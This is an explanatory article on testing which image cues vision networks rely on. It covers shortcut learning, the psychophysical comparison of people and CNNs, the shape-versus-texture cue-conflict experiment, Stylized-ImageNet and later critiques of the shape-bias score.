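# Testing whether vision models rely on the cues people expect

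## Right answers, shortcuts and giving people and models the same test

Image recognition is the task of naming what a picture shows. Since 2012 the best programs for it have been neural networks, which are layered calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes those numbers until the network's answers agree with the labels people have given to a large set of example pictures. The best-known set is ImageNet, whose standard version has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of the networks are either convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build their answers from filters applied to small regions of the image, or vision transformers, which split the image into patches and exchange information between every pair of patches. Vision-language models learn from images together with text, and many can answer questions about a picture.

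Developers usually judge an image model by its accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly. Accuracy doesn't show which cues the model used. A cue is any property of an image that can serve as evidence for the answer, such as shape, texture, colour or background, and a picture nearly always contains several. A photograph of a cow contains the cow's outline, a patterned hide, a certain range of browns and, usually, grass. The intended cue is the one that the people who built or use the model think it uses. If the model relies on the grass instead, its users may not find out until it mislabels a cow on a beach. Behavioural tests, most of them borrowed from the study of human perception, can reveal this sooner. The tester changes the cues in a picture and records how the answers change, in both people and models.

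### Stars, moons and four kinds of rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a deliberately simple example. The researchers trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same arrangement. But it had learned to use position instead of shape, so its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing when the researchers moved the objects so that position no longer went with the answer.

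Nothing in the training pictures could have corrected it, because "Is the object star-shaped?" and "Is the object at the top right or bottom left?" have the same answer for every picture. A rule based on either question fits perfectly. The network learned to use position because of its design. It was fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, which makes position easy to pick up. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have used the same shortcut.

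They use the example to sort decision rules into four nested sets. A decision rule is any fixed way of getting from a picture to an answer. The first set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer *star* if there is a white pixel anywhere", which fails because moons have white pixels too. The second contains the training solutions, which get the training pictures right. Some of these rely on accidental features of those pictures and fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. The third contains the rules that also succeed on new pictures of the same kind. The fourth contains the intended solution, which keeps working even when the pictures change in ways that its users consider irrelevant.

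| Rule for answering "star" | Training pictures | New pictures, same arrangement | Objects moved | Objects resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a white pixel | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| The picture matches a memorised training star | works | fails | fails | fails |
| The object is at top right or bottom left | works | works | fails | works |
| There are many white pixels (stars are bigger) | works | works | works | fails |
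| The object has a star's shape | works | works | works | works |

An ordinary test gives results only up to the third column of the table. Machine-learning researchers normally make one by randomly splitting a collection of pictures into training and test sets, so any coincidences in the collection appear in both. The last three rules in the table therefore get identical scores. Collecting more test pictures of the same kind doesn't help, because each new picture repeats the coincidence. To tell the rules apart, a tester needs out-of-distribution images, which differ systematically from the training images.

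A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on ordinary test images but uses an unintended cue and fails when that cue no longer predicts the answer. As the last two columns of the table show, moving the objects exposes the location rule but not the pixel-counting rule, and resizing them does the reverse. A changed test catches only shortcuts whose cue it disturbs, so passing it shows only that the model doesn't depend on that cue.

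### Who does the intending

Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". People shown stars and moons sort them by shape, which seems to them the only reasonable way to do the task. But if the same pictures were radar screens and the job was to report which sector a blip was in, location would be the intended cue and shape the distraction. They add that agreement with people isn't always the goal. In medicine, a model that uses something doctors overlook might be an improvement on them. Human behaviour is a convenient yardstick for everyday objects because the people who use such models generally expect them to rely on the same cues as people.

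Animal researchers met this problem, which they call unintended cue learning, long before computer scientists did. Geirhos and colleagues retell the story of some rats that learned to get through a maze, apparently by seeing fine differences in the colour of its walls, even though rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for odour, the rats lost the ability. The story comes from a personal communication and proves nothing by itself, but removing the suspected cue to see whether the ability survives is the same method that exposed the star-and-moon network's shortcut.

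Before 2018, most researchers expected vision models to recognize objects in photographs by their shape. In the usual account, a CNN's early layers pick out edges, later layers assemble the edges into parts such as wheels and car windows, and the last layers assemble the parts into a car. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) and trace it through the literature. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte wrote in 2015 that a network "acquires complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category". Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton described the layers in much the same way that year.

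There was evidence for the belief that CNNs recognise objects by shape. Researchers who visualised what the units in later layers respond to often saw recognisable parts of objects. In 2016, Jonas Kubilius and colleagues concluded from a long series of comparisons that CNNs implicitly learn representations of shape that reflect human shape perception. Another group reported in 2017 that CNNs, like children, give more weight to an object's shape than to its colour. Shape was also known to be the most important cue for people, who easily recognise objects in line drawings and cave paintings. But a few results did not fit well. CNNs did poorly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but not its surface, and did well on images whose overall shape had been scrambled. Nobody had yet tested people and networks on the same images in which shape conflicted with texture, the surface pattern of things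 like fur or brick. When Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues did, they found that the networks relied mostly on texture.

Global shape is the overall arrangement of an object's parts, and local shape is the contours within a small region of the object. The edges-to-parts-to-objects account is a claim about global shape, so a network that recognises a cat by the outline of one ear supports it much less than one that needs to see the whole cat.

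Saying that a model or person "uses" a cue can also mean at least three measurable things. Cue preference is which of two cues decides the answer when they conflict. Cue reliance is how much accuracy falls when a cue is removed. Cue sensitivity is how well a model or person can name the object from one cue alone. A person might be highly sensitive to texture, naming animals accurately from a patch of fur, but ignore the fur whenever an outline is available.

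### One trial, step by step

Psychophysics is the experimental study of how physical properties of a stimulus relate to what an observer reports. Gustav Fechner founded it in 1860, with questions such as how much heavier a weight must become before a person notices. Its method suits comparisons between people and vision models because observers only have to give simple answers. People recognise a dog in a fraction of a second and can't say much about how they do it, but they can answer "dog" or "cat" thousands of times while an experimenter varies the picture. A network can choose between the same labels for the same pictures, so the experimenter can give people and networks the same test.

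Most of this work uses the trial procedure from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), which compared people with three CNNs on images degraded by noise, blur, low contrast and other distortions. The observer sits in a dark room with a chin rest, a little over a metre from the monitor. A small square appears for 300 milliseconds to fix the gaze. The image, about six centimetres across, follows for 200 milliseconds. A patch of random noise, called the mask, then covers the same spot for another 200 milliseconds. Finally, 16 icons appear for 1,500 milliseconds, and the observer clicks on one, guessing if unsure. If the observer clicks more than once in that time, the last click counts. A trial with no click counts as wrong, which happened in 1.91% of trials on average.

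Anyone repeating the texture study will find that its main text gives 300 milliseconds for the image and its appendix gives 200. The appendix is right, because with 200 for the image, the parts of a trial add up to the 2,200 milliseconds it states (300 + 200 + 200 + 1,500). The original protocol also has 200.

The short display and the mask are meant to stop people from having an advantage over the network. A standard CNN processes an image in a single pass. The human brain also has many feedback connections, which run from later stages of vision to earlier ones, and given time these might let a person re-examine a difficult picture in a way that the network cannot. People can reliably identify objects in ordinary pictures in under 200 milliseconds, so the display is long enough for a first impression. The mask then interferes with further processing, though it is not certain how well. Geirhos,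 Medina Temme and colleagues claim only that it limits feedback as much as psychophysical methods can, and they cite a critic of the reasoning.

The 16 icons stand for five animals (dog, cat, bird, elephant and bear), five vehicles (car, truck, boat, bicycle and airplane) and six household objects (chair, knife, bottle, oven, keyboard and clock). These are entry-level categories, the names people use unprompted. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are much finer and include over a hundred breeds of dog, which few people could tell apart. A network trained on ImageNet gives a probability for each class, so the researchers match classes to categories using WordNet, a database of English that records, for example, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) count 227 ImageNet classes that fall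 under one of the 16 categories. The researchers ignore the network's probabilities for the rest.

The way the 227 classes are combined can change the network's answer. The 2018 distortion study added up the probabilities within each category and took the largest sum as the answer. Suppose a network spreads a total probability of 0.5 over 100 breeds of dog and puts a total of 0.2 on the two classes in another category. Summing makes the answer "dog", by 0.5 to 0.2, while averaging makes it the other category, by 0.1 to 0.005. The 2021 study uses the average, on the grounds that this is the correct calculation when all 16 categories are equally likely, as they are in the experiment. Summing favors dogs because ImageNet has so many breeds of them. The choice matters most for badly degraded images, which these experiments focus on, because a network's probabilities spread out on them.

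### Few observers, many trials

These studies use few participants by the standards of medical trials or opinion polls, but they test each one many times. The distortion study used five or six people in most of its experiments and three in one. Each person typically did 1,280 trials, which takes 47 minutes without breaks, and the study recorded 82,880 trials in total. The 2021 study recorded 85,120 trials from 90 people.

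Experimenters call this a small-N design. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend it against the common advice that psychology should respond to failed replications by recruiting more participants. They argue that more participants won't make up for weak measurement, weak theory or poor control over the sources of error. In a small-N study, each participant is a complete experiment and the next participant is a replication. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* describes the same logic in animal research, where large samples are often impossible to get.

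If someone is right about half the time, 20 trials estimate that person's accuracy with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and 1,280 trials reduce it to about 1.4. Averaging 20-trial estimates over a large crowd would give a precise figure for the crowd, but each person's estimate would still be poor. That is a serious problem when the aim is to compare one network with one person, picture by picture. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues also list conditions that a laboratory can secure and an online study cannot: timing exact to the millisecond, a calibrated screen, a fixed viewing distance, tested eyesight and no distraction from children.

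The drawback is a narrow sample. The observers in the distortion study were all students between 19 and 28, and one was an author of the paper. This probably doesn't matter for telling dogs from clocks, but the sample would be a poor basis for claims about how much people differ from one another.

### What makes a comparison fair

The obvious requirement is to show people and networks the same images, and even that takes care. In the first half of the distortion study, people saw images of 256 by 256 pixels while the networks received only the central 224 by 224. The researchers noticed this and shrank the images for the second half so that both saw the same thing. Time limits and response options need the same care, which is the reason for the mask and the 16 categories. Some differences will remain, because people have a lifetime of visual experience and networks have no equivalent of being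 hurried.

This care is needed because what a system does on a particular occasion may not show what it is able to do. Linguists and psychologists call the first performance and the second competence. A fluent speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made an error of performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers comparing people with machines had largely forgotten the distinction, although those who study infants and animals depend on it. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they know something about gravity and drop their toys because they are clumsy. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to comparisons of language models with people.

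Firestone draws three rules from published cases. One is to limit machines as people are limited. This rule comes from work on adversarial images, which are pictures with small alterations designed to make a network give a wrong answer. People usually can't see the alterations, and some researchers took this as proof that people and networks process images in profoundly different ways. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and computed alterations that still fooled them. These alterations also fooled people who saw the images briefly. For example, a cat altered to pass for a dog had features that looked doglike to people. Part of the original difference between people and networks therefore came from the eye, before any recognition took place.

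Another rule is to give people the same limits as the machines. Networks label certain patterns of visual noise as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel" with great confidence. These labels seem less absurd given that the network can't answer "meaningless stripes". Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people the same noise images and made them choose from the network's own labels. People picked the label the network had given more often than chance would predict.

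The remaining rule is that the two tests may differ when identical tests would favour one side. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) supports this rule. In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues had reduced photographs step by step, cropping them or lowering their resolution, until most people could no longer name the object. Recognition dropped sharply between one crop and a slightly smaller one. The "recognition gap", the share of people who recognised the larger crop minus the share who recognised the smaller, averaged 0.71. For computer models on the same crops, it was 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that the models lacked.

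But the crops were the ones at which people fail, so Funke and colleagues repeated the search using a network's predictions to choose the crops. They used BagNet-33, a CNN restricted to evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels. Starting from the whole image, they made smaller or coarser versions, kept the one on which the network gave the correct class the highest probability, and repeated this until every further reduction pushed that probability below 0.5. On Ullman's photographs the network's gap was 0.99, so the reported difference, that people lose recognition suddenly and machines do not, disappeared.

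People and the network still need different fragments, though this is a smaller difference. The two gaps also aren't quite on the same scale, since 0.71 comes from shares of people and 0.99 from the probabilities of a single network, which can jump from nearly one to nearly zero. So the result doesn't show that the network's collapse is steeper than the human one, but it does remove the grounds for saying that the network has no such collapse.

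Firestone also offered a difference that he thought would survive any fair test. In 2018, Junkyung Kim and colleagues had found that CNNs stayed at or near chance when asked whether two abstract shapes were the same or different, a question people find trivial. Limited eyesight, limited labels and mismatched tasks all failed to explain this, so Firestone judged the difference deep. Funke and colleagues then tried a larger network. Kim's had at most six layers, while theirs was ResNet-50, a widely used CNN with 50 layers that had already trained on ImageNet. It reached high accuracy on the same-different problems with 28,000 examples, where the earlier study had used a million. The result shows that a fair test of one network can't establish what networks in general are unable to do. With only 1,000 examples, however, ResNet-50 still learned same-different problems more slowly than spatial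 ones.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and conclude too soon that a model works like a person. Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to tell whether a drawing contained a closed outline among scattered line segments. People were right 88% of the time and the network 99.95%. This accuracy did not show that the network had grasped what "closed" means, because it fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines. People who saw white lines in place of black ones still scored 91%. BagNet-33, which uses only small patches of an image and so cannot follow a line around it, then got close to 90% on the original drawings. It relied on the length of the segments. The distracting segments were all fairly long, so a short segment with a loose end could only belong to an outline that failed to close. This result did not reveal which cue ResNet-50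 had used, but it must have been a different one, because ResNet-50 coped with drawings that had shorter distractors and BagNet-33 failed on them.

Fairness also depends on how an experimenter asks the question. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) examines an example from sound. Earlier researchers had distorted spoken commands by removing everything a speech-recognition program didn't need. The program still recognized the commands, but no one who was asked to write them down could do so, and the reported human comprehension was 0%. Lepori and Firestone made new clips by the same method but had listeners choose between two answers instead of transcribing freely, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

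| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Which of two clips is speech, and which is the same clip played backwards? | 70.6% |
| Is this single clip speech or not? | 62.2% |
| Which word completes the phrase in the clip? | 67.6% |
| The same, with the options shown only after the clip has played | 67.8% |
| What is the answer to the spoken sum? | 64.6% |

The sums are the strongest evidence, because mishearing one word is usually enough to make the answer wrong. People clearly understood some of what was said in the clips, although earlier work had recorded no human understanding of them and called them unintelligible. But people were still wrong about a third of the time with only two options, so the program's advantage remained large.

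Lepori and Firestone suggest that the dispute over shape and texture might need the same treatment. In one earlier study, people looked at pictures with conflicting cues for as long as they liked before answering. With only a glimpse, they might have relied more on texture and answered more like the networks. When Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues set the two cues against each other, they used the 200-millisecond trial, which gives people only a glimpse.

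## The cue-conflict experiment: shape against texture

The suspicion that CNNs rely on texture grew out of work with noisy pictures. Networks did badly on photographs with only a little noise, so Robert Geirhos and colleagues asked what the noise changed most. Geirhos explained in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) that an object's shape survives a lot of noise, but the local structure of the picture "gets distorted super fast when you add a bit of noise". A system that recognised objects by their texture would therefore fail with only a little noise, as the networks did. The group's texture hypothesis was that texture matters more to CNNs than global shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* tested it against the shape hypothesis.

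### Pictures with a cue missing

The researchers began with five sets of pictures in which shape and texture never conflict. The original set has 160 colour photographs, ten for each of the 16 categories, each showing one object on a white background. The greyscale set has the same photographs without colour. To make the silhouettes, the researchers filled each object with solid black and checked every picture by hand, because a program can't distinguish a car wheel, which should be black, from the hole in a doughnut, which should not. For the edge set, a standard edge-detection program turned each photograph into a line drawing.

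The texture set has 48 photographs, three per category. For animals this was easy, since a patch of elephant skin or cat fur can fill the frame. A bottle has no such surface, so the researchers used pictures of many bottles side by side. These pictures count as textures because the researchers define texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place.

Five people saw each of the original, greyscale and texture sets, and ten saw each of the other two. The networks were AlexNet, the CNN that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and three later ones, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. All four were trained on ImageNet. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

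| Correct answers (%) | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Greyscale | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Silhouettes | 44 | 49 | 48 | 54 | 75 |
| Edges | 40 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 87 |
| Texture | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The researchers replaced any picture that one of the four networks got wrong, because there is no point in giving a cat the texture of something a network can't recognise. The perfect scores on the original photographs and textures therefore reflect this selection and aren't a finding.

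Low scores on silhouettes and edges are ambiguous evidence for the texture hypothesis. These pictures keep an object's shape and have almost no texture, so a low score might mean that the network can't use shape. But a black blob on white or a page of thin lines is also very different from the photographs the network was trained on, and CNNs tend to do badly on any picture that differs a lot from their training pictures.

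The table gives some support to the second reading. A line drawing contains more of an object's shape than a silhouette does, because it also has the contours inside the outline, and people did better on the drawings. All four networks did worse on them, with ResNet-50 falling from 54% on silhouettes to 18% on drawings. If the networks' only problem were poor use of contours, it is hard to see why extra contours would hurt them. The same doubt applies to an earlier experiment by Nicholas Baker and colleagues, in which AlexNet and a close relative of VGG-16 did poorly on silhouettes and outline drawings. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reviews that experiment.

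Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted pictures that looked more like photographs and contained both cues, with each cue pointing to a different answer.

### How to put elephant skin on a cat

They made the pictures by style transfer, a technique that Leon Gatys and colleagues had introduced in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015) to repaint photographs in the style of famous artworks. Style transfer uses a CNN trained to recognise objects. Each layer contains many filters, and each filter responds more or less strongly at every position in the picture.

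*Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale Classification of Artistic Style* (2016) sets out the arithmetic. Write Fᵢₖ for the response of filter i at position k. The "content" of a picture is simply the list of these responses in the higher layers, position by position. Its "style" is a table called a Gram matrix, with one entry for every pair of filters:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

An entry is large when filters i and j respond strongly in the same places. If one filter responds to grey and another to fine wrinkles, elephant skin gives that pair a high value. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table shows which patterns occur together but not where in the picture, so it describes a texture well but captures little of a cat's shape.

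To combine the two, the program starts from a picture of random noise and computes two errors. The content error is the squared difference between the filters' responses to the new picture and their responses to the cat photograph, summed over all positions. The style error is the squared difference between the Gram matrix of the new picture and that of the elephant skin. The program repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels to reduce both errors. Reducing the content error keeps the cat's contours in place. The style error doesn't depend on position, so the skin texture spreads over the whole picture, including the area that was white background in the cat photograph.

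The best-known example is a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. ResNet-50 classified the original picture of elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 81.4%, and the original photograph of the cat as "tabby cat" with 71.1%. For the combined picture, its top three predictions were "Indian elephant" at 63.9%, "indri" (a kind of lemur), and "black swan".

With 160 objects and 48 textures, the researchers could have made 7,680 pictures. They made 1,280, which one person can get through in a single session. For each of the 256 ways of pairing a shape category with a texture category, they drew five pairs of pictures at random, so every category supplied the shape 80 times and the texture 80 times. If bears had instead supplied the shape more often than the texture, an observer who tended to click "bear" when unsure would have seemed to prefer shape. In 80 of the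 1,280 pictures, the shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle with the texture of bicycles. The researchers excluded these from the analysis, leaving 1,200 true cue-conflict images.

### Asking a question with no right answer

Ten people saw the pictures under the 200-millisecond procedure. The researchers asked them to click on the category they saw and told them there was "no right or wrong answer". In the experiments with a clear correct answer, observers could earn a bonus of up to €5 for accuracy. Those who saw conflict images got a flat rate or course credit instead, because a bonus would have required deciding which cue was correct. Everyone had practised on 320 ordinary photographs, with a beep after each mistake. Shape and texture agree in such photographs, so the practice could hardly have taught a preference for either.

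The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

A shape bias of 100% means that every answer matching either the shape or the texture category matched the shape, and 0% means that every such answer matched the texture. Child psychologists use "shape bias" in a slightly different sense, for young children's tendency to extend a newly learned name to other things of the same shape.

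An observer choosing among 16 categories can pick one that matches neither cue, and the shape-bias formula excludes these answers. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports results for a ResNet-50 that, out of every 1,000 conflict images, gave the shape category for 117, the texture category for 484, and something else for 399. Its shape bias is 117 ÷ (117 + 484), or 19.5%. A hypothetical network with 12 shape answers, 48 texture answers and 940 others would have a shape bias of 12 ÷ 60, or 20%. The two scores are nearly the same, although the first network recognised one of the two cues in most images and the second rarely did.

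### People chose shape and networks chose texture

The ten people had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet's was 42.9%, GoogLeNet's 31.2%, ResNet-50's 22.1% and VGG-16's 17.2%. All four networks classified images by texture more often than by shape, though AlexNet was fairly close to an even split.

The study included nine experiments, with 97 people and 48,560 trials in total, but the 95.9% figure comes from ten people who did 1,280 trials each. According to *Beyond accuracy* (2020), each of the ten named the shape category for between 62% and 86% of all the pictures, which averages about 78%. Roughly a fifth of their answers must therefore have matched neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks. When people's answers did match one of the cues, they almost always matched the shape.

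Other CNNs had preferences similar to those of the four networks. They included a much deeper network (ResNet-152), one with a different pattern of connections (DenseNet-121), a very compact one (SqueezeNet) and one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained their own copies of three of the four networks and got lower scores in the same order: 28.2% for AlexNet, 19.5% for ResNet-50 and 11.2% for VGG-16.

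The 95.9% result for humans might reflect how people understood the instructions more than how they see, because "Click on the object category that you see" might sound to most people like a question about shape. To test this, the researchers showed the same pictures to two more groups of ten. They told one group to ignore texture and answer by shape, and its results were almost identical to those of the neutral group. They told the other to ignore shape and answer by texture. This group still showed a substantial shape bias, and it was slower, with a median response time of 942 milliseconds against 828 for the neutral group. If people had merely been guessing what the experimenter wanted, the texture instruction should have removed the shape bias.

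The result also addresses Lepori and Firestone's suggestion about glimpses, because these people saw each picture only briefly and hardly relied on texture.

In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) showed 240 of the conflict images to 52 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 and to three adults. They mixed in ordinary photographs to help the youngest understand the task. The children answered by pointing to icons on a laminated sheet, with no time limit. Shape bias was between about 88% and 97% in every age group, so whatever produces the preference is in place before most children start school.

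In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) avoided style transfer by photographing computer models of objects such as elephants, mugs and mailboxes, covered with textures from other objects. They told 125 students which cue to name, first shape and then texture, with ten categories to choose from. When the pictures had no shading, the students were right 87% of the time about shape and 56% about texture. The task measured how well people can use each cue, not which one they prefer, but the results suggest that people prefer shape partly because texture is a slower and less reliable guide for them, even when they are trying to use it.

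Geirhos and colleagues also tried a cruder kind of conflict image, made by cutting silhouettes out of texture photographs. The 32 people who saw these images again favoured shape, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker than before. The researchers found these results much harder to interpret because shape and texture are less cleanly separated in such images, but the results suggest that the size of the networks' preference depends on how the images are made.

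### Why ImageNet doesn't demand shape

If texture alone is enough to classify ImageNet images, as position was for the stars and moons, training does not push a network to use shape. Brendel and Bethge (2019) had shown in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* that texture alone is nearly enough. They used BagNets, the family of small-patch networks that includes BagNet-33.

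A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3-by-3 filters replaced by 1-by-1 filters, which can't combine neighbouring positions. Each of its final units therefore receives information from one small square of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide in an image of 224 by 224. The network computes the evidence for each of the 1,000 classes in every square, averages it over all the squares, and outputs the class with the highest average. The arrangement of the squares doesn't affect the result. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

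BagNets do surprisingly well this way. With squares of 17 pixels they match AlexNet, putting the correct class among their five best guesses for about 80% of ImageNet's test pictures. One of their best pieces of evidence for a tench, a large fish, is human fingers against a greenish background, a shortcut that works because anglers like to pose with the tench they have caught. BagNets also recognise book jackets by the lettering, and so confuse them with printed T-shirts.

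An ordinary CNN could work this way, and Brendel and Bethge also tested whether it does. They scrambled photographs, keeping the local patterns but not the layout, which makes many of them very hard for people to recognize. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also covered up parts of a picture. Every patch counts independently in a BagNet, so if the covered parts are far enough apart, the evidence lost by covering them all at once equals the sum of the losses from covering each alone. VGG-16 came close to this for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks departed from it further, which means that they combine information over longer distances. The description "a bag of small patches" therefore fits VGG-16 quite well and ResNet-50 less well.

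Local information can include shape as well as texture. A 33-by-33-pixel patch can hold an eye or a beak, and BagNets do identify flamingos by their beaks. Their success shows that a network can do well on ImageNet without global shape, but not how much it relies on local shape.

### Repainting ImageNet

If the preference for texture comes from the training images, different images should change it. Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which texture doesn't help identify the object. They repainted every photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur repainted in thick impressionist dabs or flat blocks of colour mostly keeps its outline, but its surface texture now comes from the painting.

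They did the repainting with a faster form of style transfer, which Xun Huang and Serge Belongie had described in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017). The original method adjusts each picture step by step and would have taken far too long for more than a million of them. Changing the method also made the test fairer, because if the same technique had produced both the training pictures and the conflict images, the network might have learned to ignore the traces specific to that technique.

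The figures below are the percentages of pictures for which the network's five best guesses included the correct class. Random guessing would give 0.5%.

| Network | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on repainted | Trained and tested on repainted | Trained on repainted, tested on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
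| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The BagNet with the smallest squares reached 70.0% on photographs, not so far behind the full ResNet-50, but only 10.0% on repainted pictures, where ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Small patches are nearly enough for ImageNet but far from enough for the repainted set, so a network that does well on the repainted set has to combine information across the picture. Geirhos and colleagues take this as a clear sign that the repainting removed the local texture cues. Some local information remained, however. The BagNet with 33-pixel squares still reached 48.9%, almost a hundred times the rate of guessing, presumably by using short stretches of contour that were still intact after the repainting.

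The researchers then ran the conflict test on the ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The two models have the same architecture, so the preference for texture can't be built into the design. This is the most convincing part of the study because it goes beyond correlation. The researchers changed which cues were useful for classifying the training pictures, and the model's preference shifted as they had predicted.

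The network trained on repainted pictures also did well on ordinary photographs (82.6%), whereas the network trained on photographs did poorly on repainted ones (16.4%). The researchers conclude that what a network learns from shape carries over to ordinary pictures. They are probably right, but the comparison makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is. According to the paper's appendix, they started the training on repainted pictures with networks already trained on ImageNet, so some of the 82.6% may come from that earlier training.

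I would be more careful still with the paper's claim that a preference for shape makes networks more accurate and robust.

The network trained only on repainted pictures coped better than the ordinary network with most distortions, including noise and low contrast, but worse with blur. On ImageNet-C, a standard set of 15 kinds of corruption, its average error was 77.3, against 76.7 for the ordinary network. Networks trained on photographs and repainted pictures together did better. One of these cut the corruption error to 69.3. Another, which had a final round of training on photographs alone, was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on ImageNet, with 76.7% of its first guesses correct against 76.1%, and was better at locating objects in a scene.

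But these mixed networks did not have a strong shape bias. *Beyond accuracy* reports the shape bias of the ordinary ResNet-50 and the three networks with repainted training pictures as 20.5%, 21.4%, 34.7% and 81.4%. The network trained only on repainted pictures scored 81.4%, so neither mixed network can have scored above 34.7%, and one scored about the same as the ordinary network. Training on a greater variety of pictures may explain their gains better than shape bias does. Cutler and colleagues found a similarly small effect on their own images. When there was no shading, 42% of the counted answers from a ResNet-50 with mixed training matched the texture, against 44% for the ordinary one.

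### A preference is not an inability

The conflict test measures which cue determines the answer when shape and texture disagree. In an ordinary photograph they agree, and a network that favors texture in conflict images may still use both. The single-cue sets show how much preference for a cue can differ from sensitivity to it. People named 90% of the textures correctly, yet texture decided only about 4% of their counted answers to the conflict images. The networks named around half of the silhouettes, many times the chance rate, so they were sensitive to shape too. Hermann and colleagues could recover more information about shape from a CNN's later layers than its answers reflected.

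Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on ImageNet may be taking a shortcut. A conflict image, such as a cat with elephant skin, has no correct answer, so relying on texture is a shortcut only if the network was meant to use shape. The human answers suggest that most users would intend it to. Such images are unlikely in practice, but rain, snow and camera noise disturb texture more than shape, so a network that relies on texture may misclassify images affected by them.

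The networks' scores also depend on how strong the two cues are in these images. The researchers kept only textures that all four networks could classify, but did not check whether the networks could classify shapes on their own. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that every model tested classified images by shape more often as the background texture became fainter. People had chosen shape when the texture was at full strength.

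## Faults in the conflict images and the shape-bias score

ResNet-50's shape bias of 22% depends on the network, the 1,200 images used to test it, and how the answers are counted. Later researchers have found faults in both the images and the counting. Some of these faults undermine the conclusion that CNNs prefer texture, and others affect only comparisons between models.

### Texture covers more of the picture than shape does

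In the conflict images, texture fills the background as well as the object, while the shape takes up only part of the frame. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) suspected that this imbalance caused much of the preference for texture.

The researchers first tested the idea on artificial pictures, in which they could control the size of each cue. They drew three shapes, three patterns and four coloured circles, and defined each class by a pair of these, such as a blue circle and a plus sign. They trained a small ResNet on five classes at a time, then showed it pictures that combined cues from different classes. The network favoured the cues that covered more pixels, and its preferences reversed when the researchers made the large cues small and the small ones large. After controlling for size, they found no general preference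 for shape, texture or colour.

They then edited the original conflict images and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on them, without changing the model. The last two columns below are shares of all the images, calculated by multiplying their figures.

| Change to the images | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14% | 52% |
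| Landscape behind the object | 55.2% | 58.8% | 32% | 26% |
| White behind the object | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White, object shrunk to 50% | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50% | 7% |
| White, object shrunk to 25% | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38% | 5% |

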